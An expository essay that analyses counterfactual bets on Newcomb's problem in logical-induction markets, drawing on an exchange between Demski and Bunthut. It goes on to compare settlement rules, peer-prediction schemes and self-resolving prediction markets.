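In both cases the trader wins $5 on the performed act, as with refunded bets, but loses $5 on the other act. Selling one claim for $6 and buying the other for $5 brings in $1. Afterwards the trader either owes $11 and holds a claim worth $10, or owes $1 and holds a worthless claim. Either way, the trader pays back the dollar and breaks even.

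### Other probabilities and other stakes

The result holds for every value of p. Before the choice, the claim on one-boxing costs 10p dollars and the claim on two-boxing costs 1 + 10p. If the agent one-boxes, the prices rise by 10(1 − p), to 10 and 11. If the agent two-boxes, they fall by 10p, to 0 and 1. The prices stay a dollar apart in both cases, so a trader who buys one claim and sells the other loses on one whatever the other gains.

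A trader could try to escape by staking more on one act than on the other. Let the trader hold *a* claims on one-boxing and *b* claims on two-boxing, with negative numbers for claims sold short. The profit is then:

(a + b) × 10(1 − p) if the agent one-boxes

−(a + b) × 10p if the agent two-boxes

With equal stakes, such as a = 1 and b = −1, the sum a + b is zero and so is the profit in either case. With unequal stakes the trader can win or lose in a given round. Weighting the two results by the market's own probabilities gives the average profit:

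p × (a + b) × 10(1 − p) − (1 − p) × (a + b) × 10p = 0

To profit on average, a trader has to predict the agent's choice better than the market does. If the agent's real chance of one-boxing is q, the average profit becomes 10(a + b)(q − p). Suppose the market puts p at 1/2 but the agent one-boxes in 60 per cent of rounds. Anyone who buys a single claim, on either one-boxing or two-boxing, gains $1 a round on average. A logical trader who only buys claims on one-boxing will do well, and one who only sells claims on two-boxing will do badly. A physical trader who made the same trades would have the same results.

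In a logical inductor, even this source of profit should eventually disappear. If a simple program kept predicting the agent's choices better than p, it could exploit the market by trading ordinary shares in "the agent one-boxes". The criterion in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) rules out such exploitation.

At the physical hypothesis's prices, a claim on one-boxing pays $10 if the agent one-boxes and nothing otherwise, so it is equivalent to ten $1 shares in "the agent one-boxes". A claim on two-boxing is equivalent to the same ten shares plus a dollar. Every position the traders can take is therefore a bet on the act, though they appear to be betting on counterfactuals.

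The cancellation also holds if the predictor sometimes errs. Let f be the market's probability that the big box is full. The claims cost 10f and 1 + 10f, and once someone has looked inside the box, their prices move to 10 and 11 if it is full or to 0 and 1 if it is empty. The same algebra applies with f in place of p, and a trader can profit only by forecasting the contents of the box better than the market does.

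### A market that is partly persuaded

So far the prices have reflected only the physical hypothesis. A minority of traders with the logical hypothesis might pull the prices towards their own view and so do better. Checking this requires a rule for how a market combines its traders' beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if every trader stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, the market's price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

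Suppose that the Newcomb market averages beliefs in this way, and that the logical hypothesis holds a fixed share w of the wealth. The prices before the choice are:

Claim on one-boxing: 10w + 10p(1 − w)

Claim on two-boxing: 1 + 10p(1 − w)

If the agent one-boxes, everyone agrees that one-boxing brings $10, and the claim on two-boxing moves to a weighted average of $11 and $1, which is 11 − 10w. If the agent two-boxes, everyone agrees that two-boxing brings $1, and the claim on one-boxing moves to a weighted average of $0 and $10, which is 10w. Subtracting the old prices from the new ones shows that both claims rise by 10(1 − p)(1 − w) in the first case and fall by 10p(1 − w) in the other. They still move together, so a trader who buys one claim and sells the other still breaks even. With p at 1/2, the prices are as follows, with the claim on one-boxing given first in each pair:

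| Share held by the logical hypothesis | Before the choice | After one-boxing | After two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 and $6 | $10 and $11 | $0 and $1 |
| 10% | $5.50 and $5.50 | $10 and $10 | $1 and $1 |
| 20% | $6 and $5 | $10 and $9 | $2 and $1 |
| 100% | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 |

The bottom row shows that open bets do not favour the physical hypothesis as such. When traders who accept the logical hypothesis control the whole market, a newcomer who accepts the physical hypothesis will want to buy the claim on two-boxing for $1 and sell the claim on one-boxing for $10. The prices never move, so the newcomer breaks even as well, and a majority of either kind loses no money to the other side.

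There is also good reason to think the share would stay fixed. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that wealth in their markets shifts according to Bayes' law. After each event, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability the trader gave the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the market price. A trader who is 80 per cent confident of an event priced at 50 cents ends up with 1.6 times their wealth if it happens and 0.4 times if it does not. In a simulation with a hundred bettors who never changed their minds, an event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. After those rounds, the richest bettors were those who gave it a probability of about two thirds.

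In the Newcomb game this process leaves every trader's wealth unchanged. Traders of both kinds give probability p to "the agent one-boxes and receives $10" and probability 1 − p to "the agent two-boxes and receives $1", so the ratio is 1 in every round. The theorem does not prove that the share is constant in every market, because it covers bets that an observation settles, and traders in a logical inductor need not stake their money in the way it assumes. If the share did change while the bets were open, someone would profit. A trader who bought a claim on one-boxing and sold one on two-boxing when the logical hypothesis held a 10 per cent share would gain $1 if that share had risen to 20 per cent by settlement. The gain would come from a change in other people's opinions, with no new evidence about what two-boxing would have brought.

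The logical hypothesis's share of the market matters because the agent uses these prices to choose. The claim on two-boxing costs 1 − 10w dollars more than the claim on one-boxing, whatever the value of p. An agent that considers only the current round therefore two-boxes if the hypothesis holds less than 10 per cent of the market and one-boxes if it holds more. An agent whose market starts with the hypothesis at 5 per cent earns $1 a round, while one that starts with it at 15 per cent earns $10, and neither has any experience that would lead it to choose differently.

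The agent that starts at 5 per cent would also have no reason to experiment if it understood the bets. One-boxing has the same payoff under both hypotheses, so trying it cannot help the agent decide between them. It could be worth trying if the agent were unsure about something else, such as the predictor's accuracy. Otherwise the agent will two-box in every round, and p will fall towards zero.

### What Demski left open

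Demski did not add up the trader's bets in this way. His remark that traders who bet on $1 have probably lost their money for good is correct for the single bet. If the agent one-boxes, a trader who sold the claim on two-boxing for $6 loses $5 on it. But the same trader gains $5 from a claim on one-boxing, and the bet on $1 wins in rounds when the agent two-boxes.

He concluded only that the logical traders do not appear able to make a profit. He left open whether they must keep losing money or could break even, and whether confidence in the physical hypothesis would grow or only hold steady. He later told Bunthut that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out.

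If prices after the choice count as payoffs and the shares of the market stay fixed, a logical trader with equal stakes on the two acts breaks even in every round. One with unequal stakes breaks even on average when p is accurate, although a run of bad luck could still ruin them, as it could ruin a physical trader with the same bets. Under the same assumptions, the physical hypothesis stays exactly as dominant as it was at the start. This result is milder than the steady losses that Demski's remark suggests, but it still supports his complaint about learning, because a market that begins with too few logical traders will never bring the agent to one-box.

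## Why the agent's later beliefs set the payoff in Demski's market

The logical trader breaks even only if a claim's price after the choice counts as its payoff. When Bunthut asked why that price should count, Demski answered that a share in a logical inductor pays essentially whatever its holder can sell it for. Bunthut then doubted that resale would produce the prices Demski needed. Who is right depends on how such a market treats sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute.

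### Trading in sentences

Logical induction deals with uncertainty that more thinking could remove. For example, someone may know how to compute π without knowing whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues model such a reasoner as a market that opens once a day. Each share pays $1 if a given sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's current probability for that sentence.

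The truths come from a deductive process, a list of proved sentences that grows from day to day. It is like a public database to which mathematicians submit checked proofs. The reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

Each trader is a program that reads the history of prices, including the current day's, and places an order. For example, an order to buy three shares at 40 cents and sell two others at 30 cents costs 60 cents. The size of an order must change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, if traders bought the sentence "my own price today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would balance their orders. With smooth orders, there is always a price between those at which a trader buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

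A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its order is at most polynomial in the number of days. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed sum. A logical inductor cannot price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, because a trader who bought one share a day would risk money only until the proof appeared, and from then on would gain 50 cents on every share.

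### A share that never pays

Some sentences never appear on the list of proved sentences, and neither do their negations. Demski's example was the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the claim that no contradiction follows from the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this claim if it is true, so a market that receives only proofs from these axioms will never receive confirmation of it.

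Traders can still learn about related sentences. For example, they can check the claim that no proof of up to a thousand symbols leads to a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of such limited claims approaches $1, even if the permitted length grows very fast from day to day. The price of the general claim, which covers proofs of any length, settles strictly between zero and $1.

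A trader can still make money on a share in the general claim by reselling it. Buying at 40 cents and selling at 60 earns 20 cents, whether or not arithmetic is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between a low and a high level, the trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high. Resale is one way to profit from a sentence that proofs eventually settle, but it is the only way to turn a share back into cash if they never do.

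Demski applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has one-boxed, no later event will show what two-boxing would have brought, so whoever holds the claim on two-boxing can only sell it. The claim sells for roughly $11 when market prices mostly reflect the physical hypothesis.

This answers Bunthut's question about where the payoff comes from, but it does not show that the later beliefs are correct. The comparison with arithmetic is also imperfect, because a trader who claims that two-boxing would have brought $11 runs no risk of being refuted once the agent has one-boxed, whereas if the axioms were inconsistent, some finite proof would eventually show it and make the arithmetic share worthless.

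### Two stubborn traders

Bunthut's reply began with two traders who disagree forever about an undecidable sentence. The most one will pay for a share is less than the least the other will accept. Any price between these limits could be called the market price, so "what you can sell it for" does not specify a single number.

Suppose p is 1/2 in the Newcomb game, and a physical trader has bought the claim on two-boxing from a logical trader for $6. The agent then one-boxes. The physical trader now values the claim at $11, and the logical trader values it at $1. If the physical trader has to sell and the logical trader is the only buyer, the physical trader gets $1 and loses $5. If instead the logical trader has to buy the claim back and the physical trader is the only seller, the logical trader pays $11 and loses $5. As Bunthut pointed out, both sides can lose money on the unchosen act if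 "payout" means the price that the other side will offer.

A market maker quoting a price to both traders would prevent this double loss. Bunthut replied that the result would depend on the price the market maker chose. The logical trader, having sold a claim for $6, loses $5 to the physical trader if it costs $11 to buy back, but gains $3 if it costs $3. Every price from $1 to $11 lies between the two traders' valuations, so their beliefs alone do not determine who wins.

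### Overnight resale

Demski had failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out, and he told Bunthut it would be great if Bunthut was right. But he thought the market maker had less freedom than Bunthut supposed, because the price has to balance purchases and sales. At a price of 60 cents, for example, the buyer of a $1 share puts up 60 cents and the seller 40 cents, and whoever is right takes the dollar.

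He also suggested thinking of every share, even one that pays out late or never, as "paying out" overnight at the next day's price. A trader who still wants to hold the share must buy it again, and can always afford to because the payout equals the new price. If the two sides do not buy back in, the rest of the market determines the next price and hence their profits. Demski therefore saw no guarantee that the physical hypothesis would lose. To beat it, the logical trader has to trade at prices set mostly by people who accept that hypothesis, and those prices move against the logical trader after the choice.

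The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" shows how overnight resale works in an ordinary case. Bunthut had reread the paper's example and could not see why shares bought before the proof did not seem to pay out when it arrived. Demski was also unsure about that passage and explained his own version instead. Each day a trader pays 50 cents for a share, and each morning he gets the 50 cents back. On the morning after the proof appears, the market maker must raise the price to $1, so the trader receives $1 and makes 50 cents. After that he pays $1 and receives $1 each day, with no further profit. No proof will ever force a change in the price of shares in the unchosen act, so only the traders' opinions can change it.

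Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also contains a market maker. Each day it pools the traders' orders and looks for prices at which the pooled orders could gain at most a tiny sum, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but more than one set may qualify. The algorithm checks candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first that qualifies. If two stubborn traders left a wide range of balancing prices, the search order would determine which prices the market maker set.

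### Could the price stand still?

Bunthut next described the market he had in mind, in which the price of the unchosen act does not move. Nobody then gains or loses on that act, and the logical trader profits from the act the agent performs. For example, suppose p is 1/2 and the market maker quotes $7 for one-boxing, between the physical trader's $5 and the logical trader's $10, and $4 for two-boxing, between the physical trader's $6 and the logical trader's $1. At these prices, the logical trader wants to buy the claim on one-boxing and sell the claim on two-boxing, and the physical trader wants to take the other side.

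| Logical trader's position | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on one-boxing, bought for $7 | Moves to $10: gain of $3 | Stays at $7: no change |
| Claim on two-boxing, sold for $4 | Stays at $4: no change | Moves to $1: gain of $3 |
| Total | Gain of $3 | Gain of $3 |

The prices can stay unchanged because each still lies between the two traders' valuations. After one-boxing, the traders value the claim on two-boxing at $11 and $1, and its price is $4. After two-boxing, they value the claim on one-boxing at $0 and $10, and its price is $7. When a price does not move, the trader gets back exactly what they paid, as with a refund. The counterfactual bets therefore work as conditional ones, and the physical trader loses $3 in every round.

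Demski asked why the price should stay constant. In his example, the physical traders who control most of the market revise their opinion of the unchosen act as soon as they see the choice. He expected the price to move even if the two hypotheses had equal support.

Bunthut conceded that the answer depends on how the traders trade as well as on what they believe. He had imagined each trader buying a fixed amount below a single cut-off price and selling a fixed amount above it. The two traders' orders then cancel at every price between their cut-offs, and the market price can stay where it was. But traders might instead demand a better price for each additional share. If each trader's order is proportional to the gap between the trader's valuation and the market price, and the two traders are equally large, their orders balance only at the average of their valuations. The claim on two-boxing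 then costs $3.50 before the choice and $6 after the agent one-boxes, while the claim on one-boxing rises from $7.50 to $10. Both claims gain $2.50, and the logical trader breaks even again.

Smooth orders do not quite rule out Bunthut's version. He pointed out that traders could switch from buying to selling very steeply but still continuously, leaving a wide range of prices where their orders cancel. But he saw no reason to design traders that way except to get the result he wanted, and noted that adding traders of another kind would spoil it. If the stubborn traders' orders cancel at every price from $1 to $11, even one small trader whose orders vary within that range can decide where the market settles.

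By this point Bunthut was defending only the possibility of a constant price, and Demski had still not proved that the physical hypothesis must survive. Bunthut's remaining worry was more general. A trader's starting wealth in a logical inductor is supposed to represent the reasoner's confidence in that trader's ideas. But if two traders with the same beliefs can move prices differently because one trades more aggressively, it is unclear what confidence in a trading style means. He asked whether one could define the set of all traders who share a given trader's beliefs, and what would happen if the market put a common limit on how steeply orders may change.

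### Markets without a last day

Bunthut also raised an objection to markets in general, which he called a vague intuition. Economists argue that an ideal market has no bubbles by reasoning backwards from a final day when everything is known, including each asset's true value. Whoever holds an overpriced asset on that day takes the loss. Traders who foresee this sell a little earlier, others who foresee those sales sell earlier still, and in the ideal case the bubble bursts at once.

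The claim on two-boxing has no day on which an outcome settles its value. A trader with no opinion about Newcomb's problem will pay $11 for it today if it will sell for $11 tomorrow, and tomorrow's buyer can reason the same way about the day after. The same reasoning would sustain a steady price of $1 or $6. Resale value can therefore explain why a trader receives $11, but it gives no reason to think the claim is worth $11 rather than $1.

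Bunthut connected the objection with embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can never look back on the world after everything has happened, so he expected methods that rely on a final accounting to fail for it. Demski did not address this point in his next reply, but the two went on to discuss what it means to exploit a market. Two definitions emerged, one based on many possible final accountings and the other on none.

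### Two ways to count a trader's winnings

Garrabrant and colleagues calculate a trader's winnings separately in each world, where a world is a way of labelling every sentence true or false. On each day they consider all the worlds that respect the rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything proved so far. In each world they add the trader's cash to the value of the trader's shares, where a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over every day and every world considered that day, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

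This method can register a profit on sentences that nobody ever settles. In the paper's example, a proof shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof shows which. A trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. In every world consistent with the proof, at least ten of the shares are worth $1 each, so the trader has gained at least $5. If the two prices never moved, reselling the shares would return only the original $5.

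Demski preferred to count the money a trader actually has when each day's shares pay out at the next day's prices. On his definition, a trader exploits the market if this wealth has no upper limit over time, even if it swings up and down.

The methods can give opposite results for the same trades. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who starts with $1 and buys shares in an undecidable sentence as it gets cheaper, spending 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. Suppose the sentence is the consistency of arithmetic and its price keeps falling towards zero. After ten purchases, the trader has spent almost the whole dollar. In the worlds where arithmetic is consistent, the ten shares are worth $10, and each further purchase adds another dollar. The trader is therefore exploiting the market when gains are counted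 by worlds, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that the price of such a sentence cannot fall to zero. But the trader has lost nearly everything when the shares are valued by resale, because at a market price of under a tenth of a cent each, all ten would sell for less than one cent in total.

Demski acknowledged that the paper's definition is a stricter test of a market, but he was not persuaded that the extra strictness was worth having, because the behaviour it rules out did not seem especially irrational to him. He thought a reasoner should care about actually losing unlimited money, not about losing it in some hypothetical world. He also reported a proof that the two definitions agree for the algorithm in the paper and for a wider class of "reasonable" logical inductors. The intuition is that a reasoner who does not know the future can be sure of avoiding unlimited losses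 only by avoiding them in every world that might turn out to be real.

Demski described this proof as unpublished. His original post had also left others to verify that the logical traders would fail to profit, and a reader later asked there whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics.

### The unchosen act under each definition

Both definitions can apply to a share that pays $1 if the logical hypothesis is true of a given round. If that hypothesis has 20 per cent of the market, this logical share costs 20 cents, but the round never settles the share.

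The logical trader's usual position is equivalent to buying ten such shares, provided everyone agrees that the unchosen act would have brought one of the two sums given by the hypotheses. When the physical hypothesis sets all the prices, the logical share costs nothing. Once the agent has one-boxed, the trader has $1 left over from the two trades and a claim worth $10. The trader owes $11 in worlds where the physical hypothesis is true of the round, for a total of zero, and $1 in worlds where the logical hypothesis is true of it, for a total of $10. The totals are the same if the agent two-boxes.

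If we count gains by worlds, this trader never loses and might be gaining $10 a round, so it exploits the market. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues therefore rules out a market that always gives the logical hypothesis no weight. It also rules out one that is always certain of the logical hypothesis, since a physical trader could make the opposite trades on the same terms. If we count gains by resale, nobody gains in either market, because the price of the logical share never moves.

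| Price of the logical share | Counted by worlds | Counted by resale |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | A buyer exploits the market | Nobody gains |
| Always 5 cents | Nobody exploits the market | Nobody gains |
| Always $1 | A seller exploits the market | Nobody gains |

The two definitions disagree about the markets in the top and bottom rows, so Demski's proof, if it is correct, cannot cover those markets. The two definitions agree about the middle row. A trader who bought the logical share at 5 cents in every round would gain 95 cents a round in some worlds but lose 5 cents a round, without limit, in others.

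Worlds also determine how much a trader can spend. As Demski explained it, the limit is what the trader would have in the remaining world where they are poorest. If a proof shows that A or B is true, a trader whose bets pay $10 if A is true and $2 if B is true can spend $2. Bunthut found this questionable, because the market maker would go bankrupt if the underlying logic were inconsistent. Demski granted that a real market maker could not count on money from bets that may never pay. He kept the rule because it lets traders correct prices that contradict each other.

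This rule treats both sides of an unsettled bet as losers. Someone who buys the logical share at 20 cents is 20 cents poorer in the worst remaining world, and someone who sells it is 80 cents poorer. If each starts with $100 and makes one such bet a round, the buyer will run out of money after 500 rounds and the seller after 125. They can regain their spending power only by closing their positions at the current price, so resale prices matter to these traders even when one counts exploitation by worlds.

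The stricter definition keeps the price of the logical hypothesis from sinking towards zero over many rounds, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying ever cheaper logical shares, like the trader who bought shares in the consistency of arithmetic. But the criterion sets no particular minimum. If the price of the logical share stays at 5 cents, below the 10-cent threshold for one-boxing, no trader can use these bets to exploit the market under either definition, and the agent goes on two-boxing.

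## Rules for settling a claim about the unchosen act

A claim on the unchosen act sells for whatever the remaining traders think it is worth. For a more definite value, the buyer and seller have to write a settlement rule into the contract before the choice. The rule could use a price, a forecast or a physical test, and the rule they pick determines whether the same trades earn $10, $5 or nothing.

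### One pair of trades under five rules

Suppose again that p is 1/2 and the physical hypothesis sets the prices. A trader who accepts the logical hypothesis buys the claim on one-boxing for $5 and sells the claim on two-boxing for $6. The trader always gains $5 on the claim about the act the agent performs, so the settlement rule affects only the other claim.

If the agent one-boxes and the rule settles the two-boxing claim at *s* dollars, the trader gains 6 − *s* on that claim and 11 − *s* in total. If the agent two-boxes and the rule settles the one-boxing claim at *t* dollars, the trader gains *t* − 5 on that claim and *t* in total.

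| Value given to the unchosen act | Two-boxing, if the agent one-boxed (*s*) | One-boxing, if the agent two-boxed (*t*) | Trader's profit in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its price just before the choice | $6 | $5 | $5 |
| Its later price under the physical hypothesis | $11 | $0 | $0 |
| Its conditional expectation before the choice | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| The contents of the big box, plus $1 for two-boxing | $11 | $0 | $0 |
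| The payoff in a rerun with an agent who makes that choice | $1 | $10 | $10 |

Settling at the price just before the choice has the same effect as a refund only for people who traded at that price. Someone who bought the claim on two-boxing for $4 and saw it reach $6 before the choice would make $2, whereas a refund would return the $4. The rule therefore gives traders a reason to push the last price up or down. It also shares a weakness Garrabrant found in refunds, because a trader who keeps an act's price absurd until the agent rejects the act loses nothing.

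The later price under the physical hypothesis gives the result that Demski's market produces through resale.

Settling the claim at the conditional expectation costs believers in the physical hypothesis $10 a round. The rule looks like a fair compromise because everyone agrees on the expectation, but these believers deny that it measures what two-boxing would have brought an agent who one-boxed.

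Their complaint applies outside Newcomb's problem. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) mentions a health measure that governments can get approved only when many people are dying. Expected deaths given the measure may then be higher than expected deaths without it, even if the measure saves lives. Settling a claim on how many people would have died under the measure at the conditional expectation would reward traders who thought the measure harmful.

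### Opening the box and rerunning the game

The last two rules in the table don't depend on anyone's opinion, but their results differ by $10. Under one, the parties open the big box after the agent one-boxes, find $10, and add the dollar from the small box, for a total of $11. Under the other, they run the game again with an agent who two-boxes, which the predictor foresees, and that agent receives $1.

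The two methods differ because the parties hold different things fixed. When they open the box, they keep the prediction and change only the act. When they rerun the game, they keep the predictor's accuracy and let the prediction change with the act. With a perfect predictor they cannot keep both, since two-boxing after a forecast of one-boxing would make the forecast wrong. The parties cannot tell from the word "would" in the contract which one to give up.

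The gap remains if the predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time. Over many reruns, two-boxers would receive $1 nine times in ten and $11 otherwise, for an average of $2, while one-boxers would average $9. These averages are again the conditional expectations. If the claim is settled by opening the box, two-boxing still pays exactly $1 more than one-boxing in every round.

Nozick's case of the man who may carry a fatal gene supports opening the box to settle a bet. Suppose he chose baseball, and people bet on whether he would have had the disease if he had become an academic. They could settle the bet by testing his genes or by looking at men who did become academics, who carry the gene more often than baseball players do. Only the genetic test seems relevant, because his career could not have changed his genes.

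A one-boxer can reply that the gene influences the man's tastes but does not vary with his reasoning. The predictor is accurate about whatever the agent finally decides, so if the agent's reasoning had led to taking both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. A rerun represents that situation better, provided that the second agent differs from the first only in what leads to the other choice. But the rerun then shows what a slightly different agent receives, and a two-boxer can object that the bet was about the original agent facing the original boxes.

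### What a neutral judge could use

If the parties cannot agree on a test, they might appoint a judge. Let the judge give the logical hypothesis a probability *v*. After one-boxing, the judge values two-boxing at 11 − 10*v* dollars, and after two-boxing, the judge values one-boxing at 10*v*. Suppose that the logical hypothesis holds a share *w* of the market and that prices are averages weighted by wealth. If the agent one-boxes, the logical trader's gains on the two claims are:

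One-boxing: 10 − 10*w* − 10p(1 − *w*)

Two-boxing: 1 + 10p(1 − *w*) − (11 − 10*v*)

The terms containing p cancel, and the total is 10(*v* − *w*). The total is the same if the agent two-boxes. The trader's profit therefore depends only on how far the judge's probability for the logical hypothesis exceeds the market's.

In an evenly split market, with p at 1/2, the claim on one-boxing costs $7.50 and the claim on two-boxing costs $3.50. The logical trader loses $5 to the other side in every round if the judge is certain of the physical hypothesis, and wins $5 if the judge is certain of the logical one. Whatever the agent does, the money goes to the side that shares the judge's view.

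Even an undecided judge can favour one side. A judge who gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 would pay logical traders $3 a round in a market where they hold 20 per cent of the wealth. The ruling moves no money between traders only if *v* equals *w*, in which case the judge is repeating the market's opinion.

The judge cannot improve on this by studying the evidence, since everything the parties can observe is equally probable under both hypotheses. The judge could rule that "would" means keeping the contents of the box fixed, or that it means keeping the predictor accurate. But if the contract had specified either meaning from the start, both sides would have agreed on the price of two-boxing and had nothing to bet about. The price before the choice would have been $6 if the parties were going to open the box, and $1 if they were going to rerun the game.

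In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggested that when people talk about what would have happened, they rely on an unstated point of view. "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes sense as a conditional probability from before the trip, when the speakers did not yet know that they would come. When taking an earlier point of view does not work, people imagine an objective judge who knows only what a reasonable outsider would know. Settling the bet from the earlier point of view uses the conditional expectation, so the logical trader gets paid. Demski did not think this account of everyday language directly helps an agent decide what to do.

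His post also mentions a human supervisor who could tell an agent what would have happened if it had acted differently. This feedback would have to be sparse, and might focus on expectations that look very wrong. It would let the agent's market settle some open claims, but in Newcomb's problem the supervisor would face the same question as any other judge.

### Paying people according to what others report

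An organiser could settle a claim by what other participants later say about it, instead of appointing one judge. The risk is that participants may try to match each other's answers rather than judge the claim itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this in 1936 with a newspaper contest. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average. A sensible contestant picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes thought professional investors often behave this way.

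*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment schemes that researchers have since proposed to reward honest answers that nobody can check. One problem these schemes address closely resembles a bet on an unchosen act. Governments ask experts what a policy will do, but rarely get evidence about policies they reject.

The simplest scheme rewards people for giving the same answer. In a computer game from 2004, two players label an image and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably does not know the species. The scheme therefore collects common knowledge and discourages people from sharing what only they know.

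Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 to fix this. Suppose an editor asks reviewers whether a paper is good. All the reviewers start from the same probabilities, which the editor knows, and each forms a noisy impression of the paper. A reviewer who likes it should think it more likely that the next reviewer will too. The editor converts each verdict into a forecast of another reviewer's verdict and pays the reviewer according to the forecast's accuracy. If the other reviewers are honest, an honest verdict gives the best forecast.

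But reviewers who all agree to reject every paper earn at least as much as honest ones. When Gao and colleagues tested a simple version in 2014, repeat players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. A control group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann notes that the experiment made collusion easy and honesty effortless, so flat fees might do worse on questions that require research.

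Karger and colleagues used a related method in 2021 to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. Two teams of experienced forecasters each tried to predict the other team's median estimate. The medians were fairly similar, but two teams with the same mistaken theory would also have agreed. As Lehmann points out, the study demonstrated the method without testing its accuracy, because nobody could observe the true effects.

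### Self-resolving prediction markets

A prediction market can use its own final price to settle bets in the same way. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams 2018) proposes such markets for forecasts about the distant future and for counterfactual events, since nobody can wait for an outside event to settle them. Lehmann objects that these markets amount to a bubble with no underlying value. Bunthut had the same worry about markets without a last day. Self-resolving markets do have a last day, but on that day traders learn only the final price that their own trading produced.

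The experimental evidence is mixed. In a follow-up study, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) compared a self-resolving market with an ordinary one. According to Lehmann, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn after seeing their own random draws and the market price, and the two markets were equally accurate. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the markets. The urn also contained a definite share of black balls, about which every participant had some evidence. An earlier experiment with 78 people found self-resolving markets slightly less accurate, but its participants did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

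Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market, later published at a 2025 conference, in which they could prove that honesty is an equilibrium. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence about a yes-or-no question, sees all the earlier forecasts, and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
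3. The last trader's report serves as the reference in place of the true answer.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money according to how much their report improved on the one before it, as measured against the reference.

If the previous report was *q*₀, a trader's own report is *q* and the reference is *r*, the trader's score is

*r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

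Someone who moves the forecast from 50 to 80 per cent scores 0.33 if the reference turns out to be 90 per cent, and −0.50 if it is 30 per cent. In an equivalent version that uses shares, each "yes" share pays 90 cents if the last trader reports 90 per cent.

The flat fees and random closing are meant to stop traders from profiting by misleading whoever comes next. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first trader's evidence can lead to a probability of either 49 or 99 per cent, and the second trader knows almost nothing. Suppose the first trader's honest probability is 49 per cent and the payment rewards only agreement with the second trader. An honest report scores −0.693. If the first trader claims 99 per cent, the second believes it and reports about the same, and the first scores −0.055, because agreement on a confident forecast earns more than agreement on an uncertain one.

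This temptation disappears if the reference trader has enough evidence that the first trader lacks, since one false report then has little influence. The proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if the others are honest, relies on these conditions:

- The traders are rational and care only about their average winnings, and they all know this about one another.
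- They start from the same probabilities, called a common prior, and they all know this too.
- Different pieces of evidence lead a trader to different probabilities for the answer.
- Once the true answer is given, one trader's evidence reveals nothing further about another's.
- Every trader's evidence is informative to at least some minimum degree, and no piece of evidence is too improbable.

### Disagreement about evidence and disagreement about "would"

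These conditions could hold for a question about the big box. Suppose the predictor sometimes errs, and someone destroys the box unopened after several witnesses have each lifted it briefly. The witnesses disagree about whether it was full because it felt different to each of them. If they share a common prior and report in turn, later witnesses can infer from each report what the earlier ones felt, and the last report combines all the evidence.

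The physical and logical traders disagree for another reason. They have seen the same act and the same money and know each other's opinions, but they still give different probabilities to "two-boxing would have brought $11". Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior cannot disagree like this if their opinions are common knowledge, so if these traders are rational, they must have started from different priors.

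Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered a self-resolving market with two such groups. If the last trader belongs to one group and ignores the other, everyone in the other group is paid by a standard they reject, so they would do better to report something other than their own view. Brown and McCormick concluded that the market is not generally truthful when priors differ, though groups with very similar priors might remain mostly honest.

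In the Newcomb game, suppose that 20 per cent of the traders are logical traders, who give the logical hypothesis 90 per cent, and that the rest give it 10 per cent. Suppose also that nobody changes their mind and everyone expects the last trader to be honest. The expected final report is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent. The scoring formula rewards a trader for reporting the expected reference, so traders of both kinds should report 26 per cent, although none of them believes it. *Evidence Markets* (2026), which proposes markets that settle on evidence submitted by traders, also distinguishes a trader's belief about an event from their belief about how the market will settle.

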